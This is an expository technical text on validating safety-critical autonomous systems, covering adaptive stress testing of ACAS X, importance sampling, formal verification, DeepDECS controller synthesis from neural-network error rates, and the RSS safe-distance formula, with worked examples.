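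| Path | Step probabilities | Probability of the path | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.3 | Near-collision | −2.3 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.0081 | −4.8 | Near-collision | −4.8 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.3 | Miss by 1,000 feet | −1,000.3 |

Path A consists of three slightly unusual manoeuvres, while path B has two ordinary ones followed by a violent dive. Path A is about 12 times as likely and gets the higher reward. Adding the plain probabilities would wrongly rank B (1.81) above A (1.4). Path C is the most likely, but it ranks last because nothing goes wrong in it.

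The miss distance also guides the search toward failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, the first paper on the method by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, explains that if every miss carried the same infinite penalty, the program could not distinguish a miss by 200 feet from one by several miles. Until it happened to hit a failure, it would be little better than random sampling.

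#### How the search chooses

The team used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had become widely known through computer programs that play the board game Go. The tree starts from the initial situation, and each branch is a seed that the program has tried at a particular moment. One iteration works as follows:

1. At a moment already in the tree, the program picks the branch with the highest value of *Q* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average reward from that branch onwards, *N* is the number of visits to this moment, and *n* is the number of times the program has taken this branch. The constant *c* sets how strongly the formula favours branches with few visits.
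2. Before picking, the program adds a new random seed if the moment has fewer than 0.5 × *N*^0.85 branches. After 100 visits the limit is about 25. Without a limit, the program would spend all its time on new seeds and never return to a promising one.
3. When the encounter reaches a moment outside the tree, the program adds that moment and plays the rest of the encounter with random seeds.
4. The program then updates the averages for all the branches it used, and stores the encounter if its reward is the highest so far.

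For two aircraft, the program repeated this 2,000 times from each starting situation.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, name two weaknesses of the method. It requires accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and it can settle on a path that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They also note that if the search finds the most likely failure, no other failure is more likely. This limits the probability of each path but not the total probability of failure, since a thousand different paths with a probability of one in a million each would add up to one in a thousand.

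### What went wrong with two aircraft and with three

In the two-aircraft experiment, Lee and colleagues searched 100 starting situations drawn from the encounter model and found a near-collision in 18. The program chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make ACAS X fail, so 18% is not an estimate of how often the system fails in encounters. In each of the other 82 situations, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed one.

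The team sorted the failures by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. ACAS X had advised one aircraft to climb while it was above the other, but by the time its pilot began the climb, the aircraft was below. The system then reversed its advice, and the pilots' delay in responding again left too little time. In other failures, one aircraft turned about 1.5 times as fast as a standard turn, which shortened the time available.

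In a third group, a pilot manoeuvred hard against the advisory for five seconds before obeying it. ACAS X seemed to resolve most such encounters, and the failures generally involved very aggressive manoeuvres. In other failures, one of two aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude just before they passed. The simulation probably exaggerates these failures, because it left out the traffic alerts that real pilots receive before any advisory. Designers could make ACAS X alert earlier to guard against such manoeuvres, but it would then issue more needless advisories.

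Lee and colleagues give a likelihood for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings. This number is a probability density, not the chance that the encounter will occur, because turn and climb rates vary continuously and any exact path has a probability of zero. It is useful only for comparing paths under the same model.

In the three-aircraft experiment, the team placed the aircraft on a circle, heading for the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Some of those situations may have had no good solution, such as one in which an aircraft had another below it and a third descending from above.

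The most important failure involved the rule by which aircraft coordinate their advisories. ACAS X coordinates in pairs, so an aircraft that meets two others can receive contradictory messages about whether to go up or down. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others fly around it. The rule works for two aircraft and nearly always for three, but in some of the encounters all three received contradictory messages. ACAS X told them all to follow the same climb rate, so none flew around the others, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation.

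When the team reported this, the ACAS X developers said they already knew of the problem, and the developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were working on it. The search had therefore found a real flaw without guidance on where to look. The team also reported its other results to the developers to inform the design and the assessment of the remaining risk.

### Cases where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

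A regulator replacing one system with another also needs to know whether the new one fails in encounters that the old one handles well. Engineers could search for ACAS X failures and then replay them with TCAS, but TCAS would also fail in many of them. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes a more direct method, which became one of the FAA's tools for validating ACAS X.

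The program runs two simulators in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gives both the same seeds. The reward rises if the ACAS X aircraft have a near-collision and falls if the TCAS aircraft do. Without a near-collision, a small miss distance with ACAS X and a large one with TCAS raise the reward. The reward also includes the logarithms of the probabilities in both simulators. The aircraft fly identically until the two systems give different advice. After that, the same seed may produce different disturbances in the two simulators.

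The team searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 paths from 10 starting situations contained a near-collision when the aircraft used ACAS X. The team then swapped the systems to look for failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoids, and found 39 paths from 22 starting situations. Paths from the same start may be variants of one failure, so it is probably better to compare the number of starting situations, 10 against 22. That comparison favours ACAS X, but both numbers are small and neither is a failure rate for real traffic.

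In one of the ACAS X failures, each aircraft was approaching the other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they could not do so in time and passed through each other's altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the same direction, which brought them back together. When simulated with TCAS, the aircraft received no advisory and passed without a near-collision. In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. ACAS X avoids many needless alerts by waiting, but these encounters show that waiting can be dangerous when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

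TCAS had different problems. In one encounter, its advisories and the pilots' delayed responses were repeatedly out of sync, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near-collision. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not change it. Lee and colleagues suggest that its better tracking may have helped, since both systems have to estimate an intruder's vertical speed from coarse altitude readings.

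### A neural network for the small-drone version

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They defined a near-collision by a smaller zone, 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. They report that this performed significantly better. They varied how the aircraft moved and coordinated, and sorted the failures into broad categories.

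They argue that the method is better suited to independent testing than random simulation, because an independent tester is supposed to discover problems that nobody foresaw. Engineers often have to aim random simulation at situations they already suspect to make it find rare failures. The method works without such hints, but engineers still have to define what counts as a failure and which disturbances are possible.

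### Estimating the total risk

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failures. A regulator also wants to know how often the system will fail, and engineers estimate this with importance sampling, which draws encounters from an altered model with more dangerous events. If *p* is the probability of an encounter in the original model and *q* its probability in the altered one, a failure counts as *p*/*q*. The estimate is

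*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *p*/*q*

where *n* is the number of simulations and the sum runs over those that end in failure.

Suppose a sudden dive occurs in one encounter in 10,000, and half of all dives end in a near-collision. The true probability of failure is then 0.00005, and 1,000 ordinary simulations would most likely produce no failures. If the altered model makes the dive occur in one encounter in ten, 1,000 simulations will contain about 100 dives and 50 near-collisions. Each near-collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which equals the true probability. Ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce the same 50 failures.

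The method depends on making the right events more common. If the engineers overlook a rare kind of turn that is just as dangerous as the dive, the altered model will hardly ever produce one. The estimate will then usually be too low, and nothing in the results will show the problem. The cross-entropy method reduces this risk by repeatedly adjusting the altered model based on the failures found so far. It can still miss a kind of failure that never appears in the early rounds. According to Lee and colleagues, these methods also don't use the step-by-step structure of an encounter, whereas the tree search does.

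### Proving that an advisory is safe

Simulation can only cover a limited number of encounters, so it can never show that no failure exists. Formal proof can, for a mathematical model of the system. A simple example shows how. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches that rate. From about three seconds after the response begins, the height gained is

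*h* = 25*s* − 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25*s* − 39 feet

where *s* is the number of seconds since the pilot responded. The height reaches 100 feet when *s* is about 5.6. An advisory issued at least 11 seconds before the aircraft meet therefore always prevents a near-collision in this model. The result covers every possible time from 11 seconds upwards, where a simulation could test only a selection.

The proof also depends on every assumption. If the pilot takes eight seconds to respond to an advisory issued 11 seconds ahead, the aircraft gains only about 36 feet. In that case the proof is still valid but no longer describes the encounter.

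Lee and colleagues describe two ways researchers have applied formal methods to ACAS X. In probabilistic model checking, researchers divide the encounter into a finite number of states, and a computer examines every state and calculates the probability of a near-collision. In hybrid theorem proving, researchers describe the aircraft's motion with continuous equations, as in the example above, and prove whether an idealised set of advisories always avoids a collision. They then compare the idealised advice with the advice from the real system's core components. Where the two differ, the real advice may not be safe, and engineers can look at those states more closely.

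Unlike stress testing and importance sampling, both methods give guarantees for the entire model. But neither scales easily to a system the size of ACAS X, so the studies cover its core components and use simpler models of aircraft and pilots. The stress tests ran the complete prototype, although a search that found no failures did not guarantee that there were none.

### The Dutch simulations

Importance sampling, formal proof and stress testing all depend on models of sensors and pilots, and the strongest criticism of the ACAS X validation concerns those models. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve (2023) of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) notes that validation studies have mainly used deterministic simulations, which run each encounter once with no random variation during the encounter.

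The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, or roughly 400 years of the world's jet traffic by the figures Katz and colleagues give. However, simulating more encounters does not correct an error that affects all of them.

Conventional studies simulate an encounter with perfect altitude readings, then add a random altimeter error to the vertical distance at the closest point. But an altimeter error during a real encounter can also change the system's advice to pilots. Stroeve gives an example with ACAS Xa in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, in which only one of the two pilots responds. With perfect sensors, the system first advises that pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. With small sensor errors, it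 sometimes tells the pilot to descend faster instead, and the aircraft nearly collide.

The conventional method could not have found this failure. The combined error of the two altimeters has a standard deviation of about 76 feet, so the added error would have to be almost 17 standard deviations to reduce 1,376 feet to less than 100.

To measure the effect, Stroeve used four sets of 50,000 encounters in which the aircraft would have had a near-collision without any advisories. Both aircraft carried the same system. He compared the conventional estimates with simulations that included the altimeter errors throughout the encounter:

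| Type of encounter | Increase in estimated near-collisions, TCAS | Increase, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in climb or descent | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

All the estimates were close to zero on straight paths. In the other sets, the conventional method was too optimistic, especially for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have fitted ACAS Xa too closely to a simplification, because they tuned it using simulations that added the altimeter error afterwards. He did not test this explanation, for example by tuning a version with the fuller model.

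ACAS Xa's larger percentage increases do not mean that it is more dangerous than TCAS, because they apply to a smaller starting figure. With perfect sensors and standard pilots, it had considerably fewer near-collisions than TCAS in most of the encounters with turns or altitude changes. Stroeve also gave the encounters no probabilities, so his results cannot be converted into a collision rate for real traffic. They are good evidence that the conventional method underestimates the risk, but weak evidence of how much it does so in everyday flying.

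#### Pilots matter more than the choice of system

Stroeve's fuller model also includes pilots who respond late, respond more or less strongly than the standard assumes, or don't respond at all. These differences usually affected the number of near-collisions more than anything else in the simulations, and much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. The size of the pilots' effect depended on which of three pilot models he used. Sensor errors mostly had the smallest effect.

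Responding slowly to an advisory can be worse than ignoring it. In one simulated encounter using ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically with standard pilots, and 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored every advisory. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the system reversed its advice just as he began to follow the original instruction, and the aircraft nearly collided.

An earlier study with NLR's simulation tool shows how a comparison of collision avoidance systems can change when pilots don't always respond to advisories. In *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (2020), Stroeve, Blom and colleagues simulated two level aircraft on a collision course 10,000 times with each of two systems, TCAS and ACAS Xa. When pilots always responded, neither system had a near-collision. When pilots had an 80% probability of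 responding to each advisory, near-collisions occurred in 0.58% of runs with TCAS and 1.14% with ACAS Xa, even though average vertical separation was larger with ACAS Xa. Stroeve and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from so few encounters.

The stress tests could not have found these failures because they simulated sensors without noise and pilots who always obeyed after exactly five seconds, or three for a later advisory. The tests also could not have found a problem that Stroeve reports in ACAS Xu, the version for large drones. In his simulations, a drone that strictly followed the system's guidance for keeping its distance sometimes turned away from another aircraft and back again without ever getting past it. The two did not collide, so a search that rewards only near-collisions would have missed the encounter. The modelled pilot contributed to the problem by steering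 back to the planned route as soon as the guidance allowed, and a real pilot might have tried something else.

Lee and colleagues say they may add random sensor errors and pilot responses to the search in future. The method allows this, but the search would then need a probability for each way a pilot can respond. Stroeve and colleagues cite an analysis of a large set of recorded advisories in which pilots complied with only 56%. That figure may be too low for real emergencies, because most advisories occur during safe operations and crews may ignore those they can see are unnecessary. If engineers used it anyway, many of the most likely failures in the search would probably begin with a pilot who does nothing.

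## A mobile robot and a parking car: carrying perception errors into decisions

The designers of ACAS X could describe many of its sensor errors with simple formulas, such as a bell curve. A robot with a camera or lidar often passes its readings to a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Engineers can't derive such a network's error rate from its design, so they have to run it on examples with known answers, count the mistakes, and work out how those mistakes will affect what the robot does.

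The last step matters because the decision-making software usually cannot check the network's output. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that this software has to treat its model of the world as the truth, since it has no other source. But engineers who know how often the model is wrong can choose decision rules that allow for the errors. A team led from York does this before the robot goes into service. Researchers at fortiss, an institute in Munich, have proposed estimating the reliability of a car's perception while it drives.

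### A robot that can wait and look again

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present a method called DeepDECS in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. They apply it to a simulated robot that travels between waypoints, for example to carry goods in a warehouse. Another moving machine may cross its path. At each waypoint, a neural network uses the other machine's relative position, speed, heading and turning rate to predict whether the two are on a collision course. A controller, here a small set of rules, then decides whether the robot sets off or waits and checks again.

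The team assumes that a collision causes damage and delay but no catastrophe. It requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot finishes without a collision, and wants the best available compromise between safety and travel time.

#### Counting the network's mistakes

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the true class of each test example with the class the network assigned. DeepDECS splits this table according to whether each prediction passed a check. A prediction passes one available check if the network's confidence is at least 0.8 after a correction that brings it closer to observed frequencies. It passes another if no small change to the input could change the prediction. Calinescu and colleagues call these checks verification, but a prediction that passes can still be wrong.

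With the confidence check, their 49,000 test examples divide as follows:

| True state | Passed: "collision" | Passed: "clear" | Failed: "collision" | Failed: "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course (5,621) | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| Not on a collision course (43,379) | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The check is most useful for identifying false alarms. When there was no collision course, the network raised a false alarm on 5% of the inputs that passed the check and 50% of those that failed. Miss rates differed less, at 7% and 11% respectively.

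To use the table in a model of the robot, the engineers divide each count by its row total. For example, the probability that the network misses a collision course and still passes the check is 180 / 5,621, or about 3.2%. (The paper's worked example divides by the totals within each group instead, but its general formula uses the row totals, so that the four probabilities in a row add up to 1.)

The team assumes that one encounter in four is on a collision course. By Bayes' rule, a "clear" prediction that passed the check is then wrong 1.8% of the time, and one that failed it is wrong 9.6% of the time. A controller that receives only the word "clear" has to treat both the same way.

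#### Building the Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the present state. Unlike the Markov decision process behind ACAS X, it leaves no choices open. DeepDECS writes the controller's choices into the chain as adjustable probabilities of waiting after each kind of prediction.

The engineers first write a chain for a robot with perfect perception, and a software tool then adds the network's errors. The enlarged chain contains the true state and the network's prediction. The true state determines whether a collision happens, but the controller's choice can depend only on the prediction and the result of the check. The delivery robot's table also separated the real state from belief, and this chain adds measured probabilities.

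In the robot's chain, another machine is nearby with probability 0.8. Waiting takes 5 units of time, the trip to the next waypoint takes 9.95, and a collision adds 2.57.

The team writes its requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for statements about what a chain will do and how likely it is:

P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula requires a probability of at least 0.9 that no collision occurs before the robot is done. A similar formula, R^time[F done], stands for the expected time until the robot finishes. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates both values from the chain's equations, without simulating sample journeys.

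For one simple rule, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. If the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision, each look leads to

- a collision with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × (180 + 353) / 5,621 ≈ 0.019;
- a safe departure with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × (25,095 + 8,571) / 43,379 ≈ 0.666;
- a wait with the remaining probability of about 0.315.

After the robot waits, the same three probabilities apply again, so the overall probability of a collision is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.666), or about 2.8%.

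#### Choosing among controllers

The same calculation for three rules, with the published inputs, shows the compromise between safety and delay:

| Rule when another machine is nearby | Probability of no collision | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Always set off | 80.0% | 10.5 |
| Wait if the network predicts a collision | 97.2% | 12.3 |
| Set off only after a "clear" that passed the check | 98.8% | 14.0 |

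Without the check, the controller could reach 98.8% only by randomly ignoring most "clear" predictions and waiting. The expected time would then be about 22.6 units instead of 14.0.

Calinescu and colleagues search for such rules by varying each waiting probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 combinations with one check, and running the model checker on each combination. They discard every controller that fails the requirement of 0.9, then keep only the Pareto-optimal ones, for which no other remaining controller is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. A person still has to choose among these.

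An earlier version of the paper, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), measures how far the resulting set of controllers is from the set for a robot with perfect perception. The average distance was 0.20 without checks, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the small-change check, and 0.11 with both. Either check alone gave most of the benefit.

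To test the predictions, the team simulated 100 journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints with each selected controller. The gap between predicted and simulated results shrank quickly as the journeys got longer. This supports the arithmetic, but it does not show how the method would perform in a real warehouse, because the network's training and test data came from the same simulator.

The method also produced controllers for a system that alerts inattentive drivers in partly automated cars, using a network trained on data from people in a driving simulator. Every controller designed as if the network were always right exceeded the limits on risk or nuisance.

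#### How much the guarantee covers

Calinescu and colleagues describe the 0.9 requirement as applying to a journey, but their chain covers one trip between neighbouring waypoints. A robot that just meets the requirement on each of ten independent trips would complete all ten without a collision 35% of the time. At 98.8% per trip, it would do so 89% of the time.

They also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong would help, because the controller could use the opposite of its result. The proof assumes that the engineers know the probabilities exactly, which would require unlimited test data. Each extra check divides the same examples into smaller groups, which makes the estimates less certain. The group of 180 missed collision courses is large enough for an estimate accurate to within about 15%, but a group of five would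 not be.

The team classifies the network's errors as aleatory uncertainty, because a trained network that no longer learns will keep making them. That is reasonable for an individual error. But engineers estimate the error rate from a sample and could learn more about it, so uncertainty about the rate is epistemic. The 0.9 guarantee does not account for that uncertainty.

### What a second reading is worth

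A cautious designer might have the robot look twice before it moves. Suppose a person is present on 20% of a robot's crossings of a corridor. The detector misses 5% of people and raises a false alarm on 10% of the crossings with nobody there. If the robot goes after a single clear reading, then over all crossings:

- it drives at a person with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01;
- it stops needlessly with probability 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

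If it requires two clear readings, and the errors in them are independent:

- it drives at a person with probability 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005;
- it stops needlessly with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.152.

The second reading makes driving at a person 20 times less likely but nearly doubles the number of needless stops. It is worth having if driving at a person is at least eight times as bad as a needless stop, and few people would dispute that it is.

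The improvement depends on the errors being independent, however, and two readings from the same spot often share a cause of error, as with the cyclist hidden behind a van. Let *m* be the miss rate and *r* the correlation between errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 when the second reading always repeats the first error. Then

P(both readings miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The same formula works for false alarms. With equal correlation for both kinds of error, the results are:

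| Correlation between errors | Probability of driving at a person | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 15.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0053 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 8.0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 almost triples the danger compared with independent errors. At 0.5, the second reading reduces the danger by only about half, compared with 20-fold when errors are independent. Correlation also reduces needless stops, because a second reading that repeats the first adds few new false alarms. The worst case is a detector whose misses repeat while its false alarms are independent. With fully correlated misses, the robot would stop needlessly on 15% of crossings and be no safer than with one reading.

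The DeepDECS robot model assumes that each look is independent of the previous ones. After every wait, the model randomly draws again whether another machine is nearby, whether it is on a collision course and what the network predicts. In a real warehouse, the other machine might have broken down in the robot's path, and the network might misjudge it again in the same way.

Engineers could measure the correlation by testing the network on pairs of readings taken a few seconds apart and counting how often the second reading repeats an error in the first. They could also add a state such as "person hidden" to the chain, with a high miss rate that lasts until the robot or the person moves. They could then use the model to check whether moving half a metre before the second look is better than looking twice from the same place.

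### A parking car that estimates its own reliability

In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car at a drop-off area and the car drives itself to a free space. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis and Operational Design Domain* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies the neural network that detects objects for such a car. The car's emergency brake operates only when this network detects an obstacle within a critical distance. The safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian.

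#### From hazards to conditions

The researchers first draw a diagram of the car's abilities and link each one to the conditions it depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the angle of the sun and the lighting. They then take a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and trace its causes and consequences, drawing the causes as a fault tree. Poor visibility might cause the missed detection, and a wet surface or high speed might then prevent the car from stopping.

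Each condition becomes a measurable quantity with limits. For example, rain is heavy at 0.77 centimetres per hour or more, and fog is in the densest class when visibility is below 60 metres. These quantities describe the operational design domain.

The researchers also adjust the limits using a program that learns yes-or-no rules from simulated drives. Some of the published rules seem implausible. One puts the car outside its domain above about 44 km/h, while another puts it back inside above about 57 km/h if the rain stays below a certain level. In heavier rain, a third rule allows the car to operate when the fog value is low but not when it is high. The researchers' table gives fog as visibility, so this rule would take the car out of its domain in clearer air. The program may have learned chance patterns in the simulated data, and an engineer would need to review such rules before a car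 used them.

#### Joining the conditions in a Bayesian network

The fault tree then becomes a Bayesian network with a variable for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The same kind of network generates aircraft encounters for testing ACAS X. Experts supply the first probabilities, which simulation results can later replace.

The researchers connect these conditions to three other sources of evidence:

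- *Training data.* They measure the share of training examples that show relevant situations. As printed, this formula counts examples without regard to variety, so a thousand copies of one foggy picture would get a perfect score.
- *The detector itself.* They run it several times on the same input, each time with random parts switched off. If the results vary widely, the network is unsure. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.
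- *Testing.* They compare the detector's output with the correct answers on test data.

While the car drives, its sensors report the current conditions. The software enters these into the network and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the detector is working well enough. The result is meant to include an expected performance and a variance, which measures how uncertain that expectation is.

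An invented example shows why both are useful. Suppose the detector's true detection rate in the current conditions could be 99%, 95% or 70%:

| Conditions | Probability of 99% | Probability of 95% | Probability of 70% | Expected rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, well lit | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 97.0% | 0.004 |
| Rain at dusk | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 88.7% | 0.015 |

In rain at dusk, the expected rate is lower and the variance nearly four times as high. A detector known to find exactly 88.7% of pedestrians would have the same expected rate but no variance. Engineers could design the car around that known rate, whereas the uncertain detector might miss three pedestrians in ten.

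#### What the simulation tested

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance tried the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They gave the car a camera and lidar, changed the weather as it drove, and computed a confidence score from the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. They do not report how often the detector was right, how well calibrated the scores were, or any variances. So the simulation shows that software can compute the score during a drive, but not that the score is reliable.

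Correlated errors can affect this method too. Where the fault tree has an AND, the network multiplies the probabilities of the causes, so it keeps the tree's assumption that the causes are independent. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian on 10% of drives and the brakes are too weak on 10%. Multiplying gives a 1% probability that both happen on the same drive. But if rain falls on one drive in ten and raises each probability to 70%, both happen on about 5% of drives.

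A Bayesian network can handle this if the analysts draw arrows from rain to both events. The published list of conditions links detection to rain and braking to a wet road surface, but it doesn't connect rain to the wet surface. The missing connection does little harm if the car observes both conditions. If the car has no sensor for the road surface, the analysts need to think of adding an arrow from rain to wet road.

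### A guarantee before driving or an estimate during it

DeepDECS produces a rule for choosing actions and a probability that the rule will meet its requirement. The parking study produces a score for current conditions but does not specify the score at which the car should slow down or stop. Engineers would still have to choose that threshold and check its effect on collisions and needless stops, which is the kind of calculation DeepDECS performs.

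On the other hand, a single probability for the whole operational design domain can hide conditions in which the risk is much higher. Suppose the corridor robot takes one reading and its detector misses 2% of people by day and 17% at night, with a fifth of its crossings at night. The average miss rate is still 5%, and the average probability of driving at a person is still 1%, but at night that probability is 3.4%. A guarantee based on the average would be correct, but it would understate the risk to the night staff.

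Making a separate confusion matrix for each condition is one way to combine the advantages of both methods. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 case study, used a single set of 11,108 test samples to build its perception model for TaxiNet, a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft from camera images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) extends this work with a separate perception model, and so a separate Markov chain, for each environmental condition. A robot that could recognise the current condition could then use a controller designed for it, such as one that requires a passed check only at night. However, the robot may misjudge the condition, and each condition needs enough test data of its own.

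### When the error rates change

Both methods depend on error rates that may change once the machine is in use. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that has to work in snow. They accept that a controller may then break its requirements, and suggest adding a monitor that restarts the process with new data.

Engineers can use the Markov chain to calculate how much worse the network can get before a controller fails its requirement. In the robot example, the rule of waiting on every predicted collision meets the 0.9 requirement until the network misses about 37% of collision courses, up from 9.5%. The stricter rule meets it until the network misses about 30% of them while also passing the check, up from 3.2%. These limits assume that nothing else changes, and a monitor has to detect when the network reaches them.

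Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, built a monitor of this kind and tested it on a simulated robot. Every 1,250 steps, it checks the network's accuracy on recent data. If accuracy has fallen below 90%, a second copy of the software retrains the network, measures its errors again and computes a new controller, while the first copy keeps the robot running. In a test with inputs from far outside the original training data, the averages were:

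| Method | Accuracy | Probability of no collision | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain and compute a new controller | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Keep the old network and controller | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Replace the network's predictions with random guesses | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 |

The old network was right more often than random guessing but led to more collisions. It was accurate largely because it identified safe situations correctly, but it missed many collision courses, whereas random guessing made the robot wait half the time. Engineers therefore need the whole confusion matrix, not just the accuracy.

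Retraining clearly helped, but the test made the problem unusually severe because Fan and Lin had trained the original network on examples from one tiny region of the possible inputs.

Their work also contains a modelling error that a model checker cannot detect. They report a 93.51% probability of no collision before the change in inputs and 78.78% after it, but their printed inputs should give about 98.7% and 79.1%. The chain produces exactly the published figures if it counts a collision in a harmless case, where the robot waits for a machine on a collision course, the machine leaves, and the robot sets off with the old "collision course" value still stored. The model printed by Calinescu and colleagues also keeps the old value, although the version they ran may differ, since its predictions agreed with their simulations. A model checker calculates correctly for any chain it is given,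 so engineers have to check separately that "collision" in the chain means an actual collision.

A monitor is also harder to use outside a simulator because it needs the correct answers. The logs rarely include objects the network missed. Many false alarms also go unrecorded, because when a robot waits, nothing shows whether it would have collided.

The parking car's Bayesian network can respond at once to a change in a condition it includes. When rain starts, for example, the score falls without retraining. But the size of the fall depends on probabilities that experts may have guessed, and a condition missing from the network, such as a newly polished floor that reflects the headlights, does not affect the score directly. Monte Carlo dropout might reveal that the detector is unsure about the reflections, but it is an unreliable safeguard because learned models are often overconfident about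 inputs that were rare in their training data, as Molloy and McDermid note. The same overconfidence could let wrong predictions pass the confidence check in DeepDECS.

Khan and colleagues conclude from their survey that assurance has to continue while a system is in use. For both machines, this requires a source of correct answers other than the network. For example, the corridor robot's operator could have people check 1,000 randomly chosen "clear" readings each month against a separate ceiling camera. With the original miss rate of 5%, they should find a person in about 14 of them. If the miss rate had doubled, they should find about 27, a large enough difference to notice before anyone is hurt.

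## Safe distance on the road: stating and checking a rule for interaction

The simulated warehouse robot could use a decision rule fitted to the error rates of one neural network. A car on a public road has to deal with drivers its makers know nothing about, and a regulator needs a requirement that works for every manufacturer. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague to test. If a car follows another at 40 metres, a tester cannot tell whether it passed unless the rule states how much distance each speed requires and how hard the car in front might brake.

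Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, gave a formula for safe distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They call their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). An observer outside the car can check such a rule, so it belongs in what the York guidance calls a safe operating concept.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a rule because, it argues, test mileage cannot show that a self-driving car is safe enough. It estimates that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

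### Deriving the distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. The formula needs six quantities:

- *v* and *u*, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- *ρ*, the rear car's response time;
- *a*, its greatest acceleration during the response;
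- *b*, the braking it will at least achieve afterwards;
- *B*, the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

During the response, the rear car travels *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then needs (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) to stop. The front car needs *u*² / (2*B*). The gap has to cover the difference:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. In that case, after the two speeds become equal, the rear car is faster from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

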